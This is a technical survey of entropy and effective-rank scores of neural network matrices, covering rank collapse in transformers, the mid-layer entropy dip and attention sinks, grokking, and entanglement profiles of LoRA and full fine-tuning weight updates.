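The two products never overlap, so they are the two patterns of the new table, and the score is at most $\ln2$. If all the inputs are positive, like the temperatures 1, 2 and 3 on the rod, $u_-$ is zero and the table stays separable. Smooth functions can create more patterns. Applying a polynomial of degree $d$ to each entry can turn one pattern into up to $d+1$. For smooth functions that are not polynomials, the only general limit on the number of patterns is the size of the table.

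ReLU can also lower the score. The table with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) scores $\ln2$. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which leaves only one nonzero row and a score of 0.

### Biases and residual connections

A bias adds the same row $b^{\mathsf T}$ to every row of the table, which amounts to adding the separable table $\mathbf 1b^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. As Cirrincione notes, the rank of a sum of two tables is at most the sum of their ranks and at least the difference between them. A bias therefore changes the rank by at most one, but it can change the score by a large amount. Adding (1, 1) to each row of the separable table in the ReLU example gives twice the identity matrix, which raises the score to $\ln2$ without any nonlinear function. Adding (3, 3) to each row of the identity matrix gives singular values of 7 and 1, which lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.10. If the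 squared size of $\mathbf 1b^{\mathsf T}$ is far greater than that of the original table, the new score is always close to zero.

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output, giving $V+f(V)$. If the layer only multiplies the channels by a matrix $B$, the result is $V(I+B)$, whose rank cannot exceed that of $V$. For other layers, the limits for sums apply, and the rank can rise or fall.

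Cirrincione states that adding an attention layer's output raises the rank of almost every table whose rank is below the maximum. The proof does not establish this, because tables below the maximum rank have measure zero among all tables, so a result about "almost every" table can exclude all of them. A higher rank also need not mean a noticeably higher score, since a little noise is enough to give a separable table full rank.

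Residual connections can also make a common offset accumulate. ReLU never gives a negative output, so its outputs have a positive average even if its inputs average zero. For random weights, Everett (2026) calculates in *Transforming Rank* that this average accounts for $1/\pi$, about 32%, of the squared size of ReLU's output. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it accounts for about 19%. The score of a table with 256 channels can be at most $\ln256\approx5.55$, and one pattern with a weight of 0.32 lowers that maximum to about 4.40.

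Everett followed this average through untrained networks with 512 blocks and 256 channels, using a table with one row per input. If each block applies one weight matrix and then ReLU, all the averages have a part that points in the same direction. Residual connections add them up, and by the last block the largest spectral weight is 1.00 after rounding, so the score must be close to zero. If each block has a second weight matrix after ReLU, as in standard language models, the averages point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, and the largest weight is 0.70. With the function tanh, whose outputs average zero, it is only 0.08. (Many of Everett's other results concern the Jacobian, the matrix of how sensitive each output is to each input, and they do not carry over directly to the feature matrix.)

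### Attention and rank collapse

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Residual connections add each layer's output to a running table called the residual stream. A feed-forward layer applies the same function to each token separately, so it can change the score in all the ways described above, but it does not move information between tokens.

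Attention is the step that does move information. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, write an attention layer as

$$X'=\sum_{h=1}^{H}P_hXW_h+\mathbf 1b^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each of the $H$ terms is an attention head. The entries of $P_h$ are non-negative and each row adds up to one, so $P_h$ replaces every token's row with a weighted average of all rows. The network computes these weights from $X$, but for any one input $P_h$ is a fixed matrix. A single head therefore has the form $AVB$ and cannot raise the rank, but several heads together can.

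Suppose two tokens have rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). One head leaves each token in place, and another averages the tokens and writes the result into the second channel. The new rows are (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the score rises from 0 to 0.20. This increase depends on the two rows being different. If all tokens have identical rows, every weighted average gives that same row, and all heads, feed-forward layers and residual connections change every row in the same way. The rows then stay identical unless the network receives new information, such as the tokens' positions.

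Dong and colleagues proved that attention alone drives tokens towards this state. Their measure is the residual, which is what remains of the table after subtracting the single row that best fits all of its rows. If $r$ is the size of the residual before an attention layer and $r'$ its size afterwards, then without residual connections or feed-forward layers

$$r'\le c\,r^3,\qquad c=\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}},$$

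where $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weights and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the network compares to compute attention. The cube comes from two effects. When the tokens are nearly identical, they also compute nearly identical attention weights, and the differences between these weights are of order $r^2$. The layer then multiplies them by the remaining differences between the tokens, which are of order $r$. With $c=1$ and a starting residual of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.001 after one layer and to $10^{-9}$ after two. Over $L$ layers the exponent is $3^L$, which is why the paper calls the decline doubly exponential.

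The theorem guarantees this only if $cr^2$ is below one at the start. To test whether collapse also occurs outside that range, Dong and colleagues ran three language models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet) on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. They measured the residual relative to the whole table, the quantity relevant to the score. For a table with 128 rows, a residual equal to 1% of the table's squared size gives a score of at most 0.10. Without residual connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. Keeping the feed-forward layers did not seem to help, but Dong and colleagues caution that these layers were then receiving inputs unlike those they had been trained on.

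Residual connections help counter collapse because they let the original table pass through every layer unchanged. Dong and colleagues show that, with these connections, some choices of weights preserve the residual at any depth, but they do not prove that all choices do. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, a 2025 paper on a modified form of attention, reports that carrying a hidden state from layer to layer can also reduce collapse, even without residual connections.

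Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no part, because it cannot raise the rank. But a table can have full rank and still be close to collapse, so rank alone can't show whether layer normalisation has an effect. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) restates a theorem by Wu and colleagues in which tokens still converge exponentially in a network of attention and layer normalisation. Cirrincione notes that the theorem covers only certain classes of value matrices, which are part of $W_h$. For other cases, according to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that such networks can settle at any rank from one to the maximum. They also found that collapse is slower if each token can attend only to some of the others.

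*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates how similar tokens become in an untrained transformer that processes very long texts. The result depends on the scale of the weights that determine attention. Below a critical scale, attention is nearly uniform, and a single attention layer without a residual connection makes all tokens point in the same direction. Above it, each token attends to only a few others, and the tokens remain different, but training becomes unstable. The theory also gives the minimum residual connection strength that keeps tokens from collapsing onto one direction at a given depth. In a test, 60-layer models that started in either the collapsed or the unstable regime failed to train.

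Their measure is the average cosine of the angle between two tokens' rows, which we can convert to a score in a simple case. If 128 rows have equal length and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, the largest spectral weight is $(1+127\rho)/128$ and the other 127 weights are equal to each other. The score is then 4.67 for $\rho=0.1$, 0.80 for $\rho=0.9$, and 0 for $\rho=1$.

Collapse can also happen during training. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, trained small language models with 12 and 24 blocks and then gradually scaled down the residual connection. The models stayed healthy when it was multiplied by 0.1 and collapsed at 0.02 to 0.03. The stable rank, measured after subtracting the average token, fell to nearly 1, and the models predicted text about as well as a model that uses only token frequencies. Restoring the connection brought the stable rank back in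 all 18 models, but this took a factor at least 12 times higher than the one at which they had collapsed. Even with the stable rank restored, their prediction error stayed above that of a healthy model.

### Changes in score and transfer between positions

Rank collapse might suggest that the score falls when information moves between tokens, while the Fourier layer might suggest that it rises. In fact, every combination is possible even for tables with two rows and two channels:

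| Operation | Rows before | Rows after | Score | Do the rows affect each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier layer with two channel matrices | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (½, ½), (½, −½) | 0 → 0.69 | yes |
| ReLU | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 → 0.69 | no |
| Swap the rows | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (3, 0) | 0.33 → 0.33 | yes |
| Swap the channels | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 3), (1, 0) | 0.33 → 0.33 | no |
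| Average the rows | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5) | 0.33 → 0 | yes |
| Delete the second channel | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 0) | 0.33 → 0 | no |

The score can therefore rise when nothing moves between positions, and it can stay the same when each position's entire content moves to another position. We cannot determine from a change in the score alone whether a layer has transferred information.

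Computing the score before and after the nonlinear function in each layer, as Song and colleagues do, separates the effect of the linear steps from that of the nonlinear function. But a rise across a linear step doesn't prove transfer, even if the step has no bias. In such a step, a separable table can gain patterns only through a sum of several maps. A layer that multiplies the first row by one channel matrix and the second row by another is also a sum of this kind, and it can raise the score from 0 to $\ln2$ while keeping the rows entirely separate.

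The score of an attention matrix $P_h$, which Chen and colleagues measure, also doesn't track how much information the head moves between tokens. If every token attends only to itself, $P_h$ is the identity matrix and has the highest possible score, but the head moves no information between tokens. If every token attends equally to all tokens, $P_h$ is separable and scores 0, although every token receives information from all the others.

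A direct test of transfer is to change one row of a layer's input and see which other rows of its output change. In the ReLU example, changing the first input row never affects the second output row, but when the rows are swapped, it affects only that row.

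## What do hidden-state scores show across depth and during training?

In many language models, the score is lowest in the middle layers. A single token with an extremely large feature vector is enough to produce this whole dip. Researchers who measure the score there, usually under the name matrix-based entropy, tend to interpret the dip as useful compression, in which the model discards unneeded detail. But studies of training, errors and fine-tuning reach different conclusions about whether a low score is a good sign.

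### The dip in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored two tables at every layer. The first has a row for each token of a single prompt, and they call its score the prompt entropy. The second has a row for each prompt in a data set, which is the average of that prompt's token vectors, and they call its score the dataset entropy. They did not centre either table, meaning they did not subtract the column averages.

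On text from Wikipedia, prompt entropy changes across layers differently in three kinds of language model. Pythia is a transformer that predicts the next token and can attend only to earlier tokens. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones have deeper dips. BERT fills in missing words and can attend in both directions, and its prompt entropy stays high throughout. Mamba predicts the next token like Pythia, but instead of attention it has a running state that it updates token by token. Its prompt entropy is fairly flat.

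Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on next-token prediction. They tested five vision transformers, and AIM, the one that predicts the next patch of an image, had a similar dip. But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token and has almost no dip, so this kind of training isn't enough on its own to cause it.

Skean and colleagues checked whether the middle layers are useful by taking each layer's output as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text for purposes such as search. They tested the embeddings on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and judging sentence similarity. In nearly every task some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

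*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same group, reports average scores for individual models. Pythia-410M scored 49.8% with its last layer and 53.3% with its best, while a 130-million-parameter Mamba model scored 46.9% and 50.9%. Part of these gains comes from choosing the layer after seeing the results, since the best layer can never do worse than the last. Mamba gained slightly more than Pythia, so a model's middle layers can be better than its last layer without a deep dip in entropy.

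For Pythia-410M, *Layer by Layer* also reports a strong inverse association between entropy and task performance, but three other measures had even stronger associations. Two assess whether slightly altered copies of a text get similar vectors, and the third assesses how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next bends. The entropy result is weak evidence for entropy in particular. A model has few layers and neighbouring layers are similar, so almost any quantity that dips or peaks in the middle layers will correlate with a performance curve that peaks there.

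One of the paper's theorems has an inequality reversed, which affects comparisons with other work. The effective rank computed from unsquared singular values is never smaller than the exponential of the score, as the worked example with singular values 3, 1 and 1 illustrates. The paper's proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both add up to one, which is possible only for a separable table.

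### One very long row

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the dip to the first token. They computed the same uncentred score for six models on about 7,500 school maths problems. In the early layers, the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy dropped at the same layers. The correlation between the changes in length and entropy averaged −0.9 across models.

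They also proved that such a vector forces the score down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other rows. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the direction of the first row. The largest squared singular value is at least as large as the part of the table that lies along any one direction, so

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,\qquad p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

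If $M$ is far larger than $R$, the first spectral weight is close to one and the score is close to zero, whatever the other tokens are. Suppose a prompt has 128 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, and the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The score is then 0.002. Without the first token, it is $\ln127\approx4.84$, the maximum for 127 rows.

An intervention supports this explanation. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first block's feed-forward layer adds to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M, the long vector builds up in several stages, and the dip disappeared only when they removed all of them. The result also fits the observation in *Layer by Layer* that entropy falls when a residual connection adds a layer's output to the residual stream, while the output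 itself is only mildly compressed. The long vector is in the residual stream, so it dominates any table taken from there.

Leaving out the first token or scaling every row to length one would remove the effect, but centring the table would not, because one row would still be far longer than the others. Dataset entropy has the same problem if the first token's vector is nearly the same in every prompt, because that vector then dominates every average.

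Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless believe that the middle layers perform a distinct kind of computation. Many attention heads in these layers attend mostly to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the other tokens, so little information moves between them. But in rank collapse, the score falls because attention averages the tokens. A low score can therefore occur with either a lot of mixing between tokens or very little.

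They also argue that embedding tasks work best in this middle phase, while generating text needs the model's full depth. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) qualifies this with results on multiple-choice questions. In Pythia models, the accuracy of answers from intermediate layers peaks after effective rank reaches its minimum, when the rank is rising again and the late layers are comparing the options.

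### Scores of individual prompts and answers

Averages over many prompts can hide large differences between them. In some middle layers of the transformers in *Does Representation Matter?*, the prompt entropies formed two separate clusters. The pattern was clearest for a set of medical questions and did not occur in Mamba. Skean and colleagues found that prompt length did not explain the clusters, and they saw no difference in difficulty or vocabulary when they read the prompts. They also searched the training data for matching medical articles and found matches equally often for prompts in both clusters.

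They did not identify the cause. One possible cause is an extremely long vector that appears in only some prompts. The first token is an unlikely source because its vector grows at the same layer for every input. But such vectors also occur on punctuation and other separators, which vary between prompts. Neither group tested this explanation.

The 2024 study also compared entropy with accuracy across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In Llama-3 8B, subjects with lower entropy in the intermediate layers tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.43, so entropy accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy. The study found no such relationship in Mamba2-8B and suggested that Llama's compression helps it discard irrelevant detail. But Mamba2 answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its differences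 between subjects were probably mostly unpredictable noise.

In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) use a closely related quantity to detect wrong answers. Their table is not centred and has one row for each token of the model's answer, so it leaves out the prompt's first token and its long vector. They compute the table's order-2 Rényi entropy, divide it by the logarithm of the number of tokens, and average over all layers to get a score $\tilde S$. They expect $\tilde S$ to be high when the model has no reliable fact to draw on and its hidden states spread over many directions.

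Their final measure is $(1+\tilde S)\,\bar R$, where $\bar R$ measures how uncertain the model was about individual tokens. They evaluated it with the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random wrong answer as less reliable than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over three models and six sets of questions, the measure averaged 0.676, compared with 0.655 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no hidden states.

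It is unclear how much of this small gain comes from the entropy. LogTokU, an existing method that estimates uncertainty from the model's raw outputs for each token before they become probabilities, averaged 0.574. Medina and colleagues multiplied the same kind of token score by $1+\tilde S$ and also got 0.574. Adding the two signals gave 0.621, and they concluded that multiplying is better. However, a more negative $\bar R$ means more uncertainty in their convention, and they added the entropy with a plus sign, so high entropy counted as confidence. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of addition.

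A plot of one model's answers to trivia questions provides more direct evidence. Among answers with low token uncertainty, the entropy of the hidden states still separated many wrong answers from correct ones. The method could be most useful for catching these errors, because token probabilities alone would miss them.

### The entropy of the predicted next token

"Entropy across layers" can also refer to the entropy of next-token predictions. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) takes one token's vector after each layer and passes it through the model's readout, as if that layer were the last. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the paper computes the Shannon entropy of those probabilities. A high value means that the probability at that layer is spread over many possible next tokens.

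Entropy-Lens uses the same formula as the score but applies it to different probabilities. The score uses the spectral weights of a table with many rows, while Entropy-Lens needs only one vector and depends on the readout. If all tokens in a prompt had identical vectors, the score would be 0, but the next-token prediction could still be nearly certain or completely open. Applying the same rotation to all vectors leaves the score unchanged but can completely change the predictions.

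In Llama models, hidden-state entropy and prediction entropy move in opposite directions. Hidden-state entropy is close to zero in the middle layers, where Ali and colleagues found a long plateau of high prediction entropy. In the GPT models they tested, prediction entropy started high and gradually fell. Models of the same family had similar prediction-entropy curves at different sizes after the researchers rescaled the depth. These curves show how a model narrows down its next word and are not evidence about the hidden-state score.

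### Hidden states during training

The dip develops during training. In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy in the middle layers fell between the first training step and the last (step 143,000), while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the dip and the long first vector appeared together around step 1,000 in two Pythia models.

Other measurements do not fall steadily. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the effective dimension of the later layers in Pythia-1.4B dropped sharply at first, recovered and fell again late in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) also reports a late fall, using RankMe, an effective rank based on unsquared singular values. The fall was largest in models trained on formal logic before ordinary text. The paper interprets this fall as a more efficient organisation of the features.

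A fall in entropy can also precede a sudden improvement. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in small transformers that learned arithmetic with remainders. They centred a table with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate of the last hidden layer, then divided its entropy by the maximum possible value. In all ten runs, this normalised entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network solved new examples, by an average of 1,020 steps.

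When Truong and colleagues mixed the representations during training to stop the entropy from falling, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. In a larger test that kept the overall size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps. But the entropy also fell in simpler networks without attention, which never learned to solve new examples. They conclude that in their setting the fall is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. With only ten runs, they estimate that the true share of runs that follow the pattern could be as low as 69%.

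### Gradients and weights

Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, measured how training examples influence one another. Imagine a table $G$ with a row for each input and a column for each parameter of the network, whose entries give how strongly the output for that input responds to that parameter. Its Gram matrix $\Theta=GG^{\mathsf T}$ is called the neural tangent kernel. For a small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the output for input $x_p$ changes by approximately

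$$\Delta f(x_p)\approx-\eta\sum_i\Theta_{pi}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_i)},$$

where $L$ is the training error. The entry $\Theta_{pi}$ therefore determines how much learning from example $i$ changes the output for example $p$. The entropy of the kernel's normalised eigenvalues is the score of $G$, uncentred, and does not directly measure the hidden states.

In networks trained on handwritten digits, the entropy usually fell early in training, while the error dropped quickly. It stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones, which usually reached lower errors. Tovey and colleagues call the fall information compression and the rise structure formation, and they propose that the rise marks the beginning of deep learning proper. Width raised the entropy more consistently than depth did. Extra layers lowered it before training, but after training, networks that were both deep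 and wide had the highest entropy with ReLU, though not with tanh.

The entropy also rose in five larger models, including an image classifier and a transformer that labelled parts of speech in ancient Greek. In a network that learned to play Pong, the entropy jumped after about 1,000 games, just before the network began to win.

A rise in entropy isn't always desirable, though. The entropy is highest when $\Theta$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Learning from one example then has no effect on the output for any other, as in a network that only memorises. At the other extreme, when $G$ is separable, the outputs for all examples can change only in fixed proportions to one another. A network that generalises well needs an entropy between these extremes, and the best level depends on the task.

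Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite trend in a table of weights. He trained networks with 100 inputs and 600 hidden units to output the input's component along one fixed direction. His table has a column for each hidden unit, containing its input weights multiplied by its output weight. The table is uncentred and involves no input data. He computed the entropy from the unsquared singular values, so it is related to the score but not identical to it.

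With 80 training examples, the network fitted them perfectly but failed on new ones, and the entropy was about 4, about the same as with random weights. With 200,000 examples, it learned the rule, and the entropy was about 2. With around 60,000 examples, roughly as many as the network had weights, the entropy was higher than with random weights, and Ariosto could not explain why.

A perfect solution would have all columns parallel and an entropy of 0. Ariosto shows that tiny deviations from this solution can raise the entropy to 2. This happens because the singular values are not squared. If one singular value is large and the other 99 are small and equal, an unsquared entropy of 2 corresponds to a score of only about 0.02 with squaring, which would make the trained network almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. The low value is also specific to this task, since a rule that depended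 on ten directions would need at least ten patterns.

### Is a low score good or bad?

The studies do not agree on a direction, partly because they measure different tables:

| Study | Table | Centred? | Interpretation of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues, *Layer by Layer* | tokens or prompts × coordinates | no | useful compression |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | tokens × coordinates | no | one dominant token |
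| Medina and colleagues | tokens of an answer × coordinates | no | coherent answer |
| Truong and colleagues | inputs × coordinates | yes | generalisation may follow |
| Tovey and colleagues | inputs × parameters (gradients) | no | network too small for rich features |
| Ariosto | inputs × hidden units (weights) | no | feature learning |

Interpretations also differ when the table is the same. *Layer by Layer* compares Llama-3 8B with two versions adapted by other researchers for embedding tasks. Both adapted versions gave more similar vectors to altered copies of a text, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other. The paper also finds higher prompt entropy in a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. Skean and colleagues consider this a good sign because the model may be keeping more context, but they regard low entropy in Pythia as successful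 filtering.

Work on rank collapse treats low scores as damage. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* replaced GPT-2's attention weights with low-rank approximations. The effective rank at layer 8 fell from 4.21 to 3.55, and the token representations became more alike. In an untrained model, which had no learned information to preserve, the same kind of compression raised the effective rank of the last layer from 17 to 40.

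For weights, too, whether a higher or lower score is better depends on the task. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the readout matrices of many small language models. Models whose readout matrix had a higher effective rank tended to predict text better, but many poor models also had a high rank. A readout has to distinguish thousands of possible next tokens, so it makes sense that it needs more patterns than Ariosto's network, which had to find only one direction.

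*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) applies both interpretations to falls in effective rank within a single model. It fine-tuned a language model to forecast time series and tracked the effective rank of the hidden states' covariance matrix, which is normally computed from centred data. The rank fell moderately for time series, which the paper calls selective compression, and sharply for text, which it attributes to forgetting. The time-series fall can be called useful because forecasting errors fell along with the rank.

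## What do the scores of weight updates and attention matrices show?

Chen and colleagues found that two methods of fine-tuning Llama models can produce weight updates with very different scores but similar test losses, while the scores of the attention matrices barely change. They concluded that attention hides the differences between the updates. A simpler explanation fits their results about as well: the updates are small compared with the model's original weights, and an update's score doesn't depend on how large the update is.

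### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples, such as instructions with good answers. It turns a weight matrix $W_0$ into $W_0+\Delta W$. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of $W_0$. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves $W_0$ as it is and learns two narrow matrices whose product is the update:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the rank of $\Delta W$ is at most $r$. The factor $\alpha$ scales the update. For a $2{,}048 \times 2{,}048$ matrix and $r=256$, LoRA trains about 1.05 million numbers instead of 4.19 million.

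Chen and colleagues studied the updates to two matrices in each attention layer. The query matrix $W_Q$ helps determine how strongly each token attends to the others, and the value matrix $W_V$ determines what it receives from them. Most of their experiments used a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and 5,000 examples from Tulu3, a collection of instructions, with 5% set aside for testing. The default settings were $r=256$ and $\alpha=16$. They repeated parts of the study with an 8-billion-parameter model and with OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems.

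### One matrix, many scores

The ordinary score of a weight update has one bipartition, rows against columns. Chen and colleagues obtained many more by splitting the row and column numbers into digits:

1. Factor the two dimensions of the matrix into primes. For 2,048 rows and columns, this gives eleven 2s for each.
2. Replace the row number by eleven binary digits and the column number by eleven more. Each entry of the matrix now has an address of 22 digits.
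3. Write this 22-index table as a matrix product state, a chain of 22 small tables. A singular value decomposition splits off the first digit, a second one splits off the next, and so on.
4. Compute the score at each of the 21 cuts between neighbouring digits.

At cut $k$, the first $k$ digits label the rows of a table and the remaining digits label its columns. The scores from all the cuts form a profile. Only the cut after the last row digit gives the score of the original matrix. The chain makes the calculation convenient to organise, but reshaping the matrix separately for each cut would give the same scores.

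A 4 by 4 matrix has three cuts. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and number its rows and columns 00, 01, 10 and 11. At the first cut, we lay rows 00 and 01 end to end to form one long row, and rows 10 and 11 to form another. The result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rows are perpendicular and equally long, so the score is $\ln2\approx0.69$. The middle cut gives $M$ itself, which is separable and scores 0. The last cut separates the final column digit from everything else and again gives 0.69. The profile is therefore high at both ends and zero in the middle, even though $M$ has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

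The outer scores depend on how we number the rows and columns. If we move the fourth row and column into second place, the four ones form a block in the upper left corner, and every score becomes 0. The order of the digits matters too. If we alternate between row and column digits, the middle cut compares the first digit of each with the second digit of each, and its score rises to the maximum:

| Arrangement of the same numbers | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 |
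|---|---|---|---|
| Row digits, then column digits | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The same, with the fourth row and column moved to second place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row and column digits alternating | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues put the row digits first and sort the prime factors from smallest to largest. Sorting makes no difference when all the factors are 2. But the factors of 3,072 columns include a 3, and putting it first gives different cuts from putting it last.

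Some cuts have a natural meaning. The rows of a query matrix come in blocks, one for each attention head, so the first few row digits select the head. The columns correspond to coordinates of the token vectors. Renumbering these coordinates throughout the network would change the profile without changing what the network computes. The score at the row-column cut would stay the same.

### Volume laws and area laws

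Physicists use such profiles to classify chains of particles. Under a volume law, the entropy of a block of neighbouring particles grows in proportion to the block's length. Under an area law, it levels off as the block grows, because only particles near the block's ends contribute. Critical systems, which are at a transition between phases, fall between the two, and their entropy grows with the logarithm of the block's length.

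In the profile of a matrix, each digit corresponds to a particle. Under a volume law, each further digit adds a fixed amount to the score, at most $\ln2$, until the shorter side of the table stops growing. A random matrix follows this law closely. The outer part of a profile is rarely surprising because the table there is long, and long random tables score close to the maximum. After five digits, for example, the table is 32 by 131,072. The central cuts, where the table is nearly square, allow a larger difference.

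### A dip in the middle of the profile

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the entanglement entropy of the weight updates followed a volume law at the outer cuts and dipped near the centre. They call this dip the entanglement valley. With LoRA at $\alpha=16$, the dip deepened during training. With full fine-tuning, it gradually became shallower, and by the end it had almost disappeared for the value matrix but was still clearly visible for the query matrix. LoRA updates from the 8-billion-parameter model and from the reasoning data had similar dips.

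Part of the dip under LoRA is unavoidable, whatever the model has learned, because the update's rank limits the score at the three central cuts. At the row-column cut, the table is $\Delta W$ itself, which has at most $r$ patterns, so its score is at most $\ln r$. With $r=256$ the limit is 5.55, well below the 7.12 of a random matrix with 2,048 rows and columns. One cut to the left or right, the extra digit can double the number of patterns to 512, which limits the score to 6.24, still below the random profile. Two cuts away, the rank imposes no limit beyond the size of the table.

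Chen and colleagues also argue that a typical LoRA update has near-maximal scores away from the centre. They assume that $A$ and $B$ both start out random, but in standard LoRA $B$ starts at zero, so there is no update to score until the first training step.

The rank limit can't explain why the dip deepens. After one training step, the score at the middle cut rose with $r$, but after 1,000 steps higher ranks hardly raised it. Chen and colleagues conclude that LoRA cannot represent the high entropy of a full update, and also that it leaves much of its capacity unused. The second conclusion weakens the first as an explanation, because if a LoRA update stays well below its limit, something other than the limit must keep its score low.

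Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and the cause of its early dip is less clear. The gradient of a weight matrix for a single token is one column times one row, so the first updates may consist of a few strong patterns. Later steps add many more patterns, along with noise from the random choice of examples. Noise raises the score even when it accounts for little of the update's total squared size, so if the dip fills in, the cause could be richer learning or a noisier update.

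Raising $\alpha$ from 16 to 256 also changed the profile, making the dip shallower for the query matrix and lifting it for the value matrix, which brought LoRA closer to full fine-tuning. The higher $\alpha$ also lowered the learning rate at which LoRA worked best, again towards the value for full fine-tuning. The profiles reflect the training settings but do not show which settings are better. The test loss was lowest at about $\alpha=16$ and roughly the same at $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=64$, although the scores at the middle cut differed.

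The spectral weights contain structure that the score does not capture. Chen and colleagues compared their distribution at various cuts with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution expected for random matrices. The two differed, especially in the tails, even though the scores away from the centre were close to the maximum.

They also tested a variant of LoRA that they call MPS adaptation, which replaces $A$ with a chain of two smaller tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, their example has 1.57 million trainable numbers, compared with 2.10 million for LoRA. The profile had two dips when the rank and the size of the link were both 4, and one dip when both were 32. Judging from the construction, the second dip probably appears because the link between the two tables limits the number of patterns at a second cut, inside the column digits, just as the rank limits it at the row-column cut. A limit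 of 4 is severe there, but a limit of 32 hardly matters because one side of the table has only slightly more than 32 entries.

### Low scores in attention matrices

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to individual attention heads' matrices, using text lengths such as 1,024 tokens. The order of the digits has a clear meaning here, since the first digit shows whether a token is in the first or second half of the text. The scores were far below the maximum and rose only slowly from the edge of the profile before levelling off. They changed little during training or when $\alpha$ varied between moderate values, and results were similar for the larger model and the second data set.

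*Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) independently supports the low values. In a trained GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank of an attention matrix was 1.18. A matrix with that stable rank has a largest spectral weight of 0.85, so its score can be at most about 1.5, compared with a ceiling of 6.93. The median effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, was 314, so the matrices also had a long tail of weak patterns besides the dominant one.

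An attention matrix has a low score when most tokens distribute their attention in the same way, for example when they all attend mainly to the first token. Chen and colleagues take the low scores to mean that the correlations in a head are highly localised, but the most local attention, in which each token attends only to itself, has the highest possible score.

The weak patterns can strongly affect the model's predictions. In *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026), attention matrices had an effective rank of about 40, again from unsquared values. Keeping only the 33 strongest patterns in a trained model's attention gave a perplexity of 10.6 (lower is better), while keeping only the 3 strongest gave 49.7. The score of an attention matrix could therefore stay almost constant while patterns that affect the output change.

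### The effect of the causal mask

Llama models use a causal mask, which sets each token's attention to later tokens to zero. Chen and colleagues suspected that these zeros contribute to the low scores, so they recomputed the attention matrices without the mask. The scores rose substantially in some heads, including head 10, their main example, and hardly changed in others.

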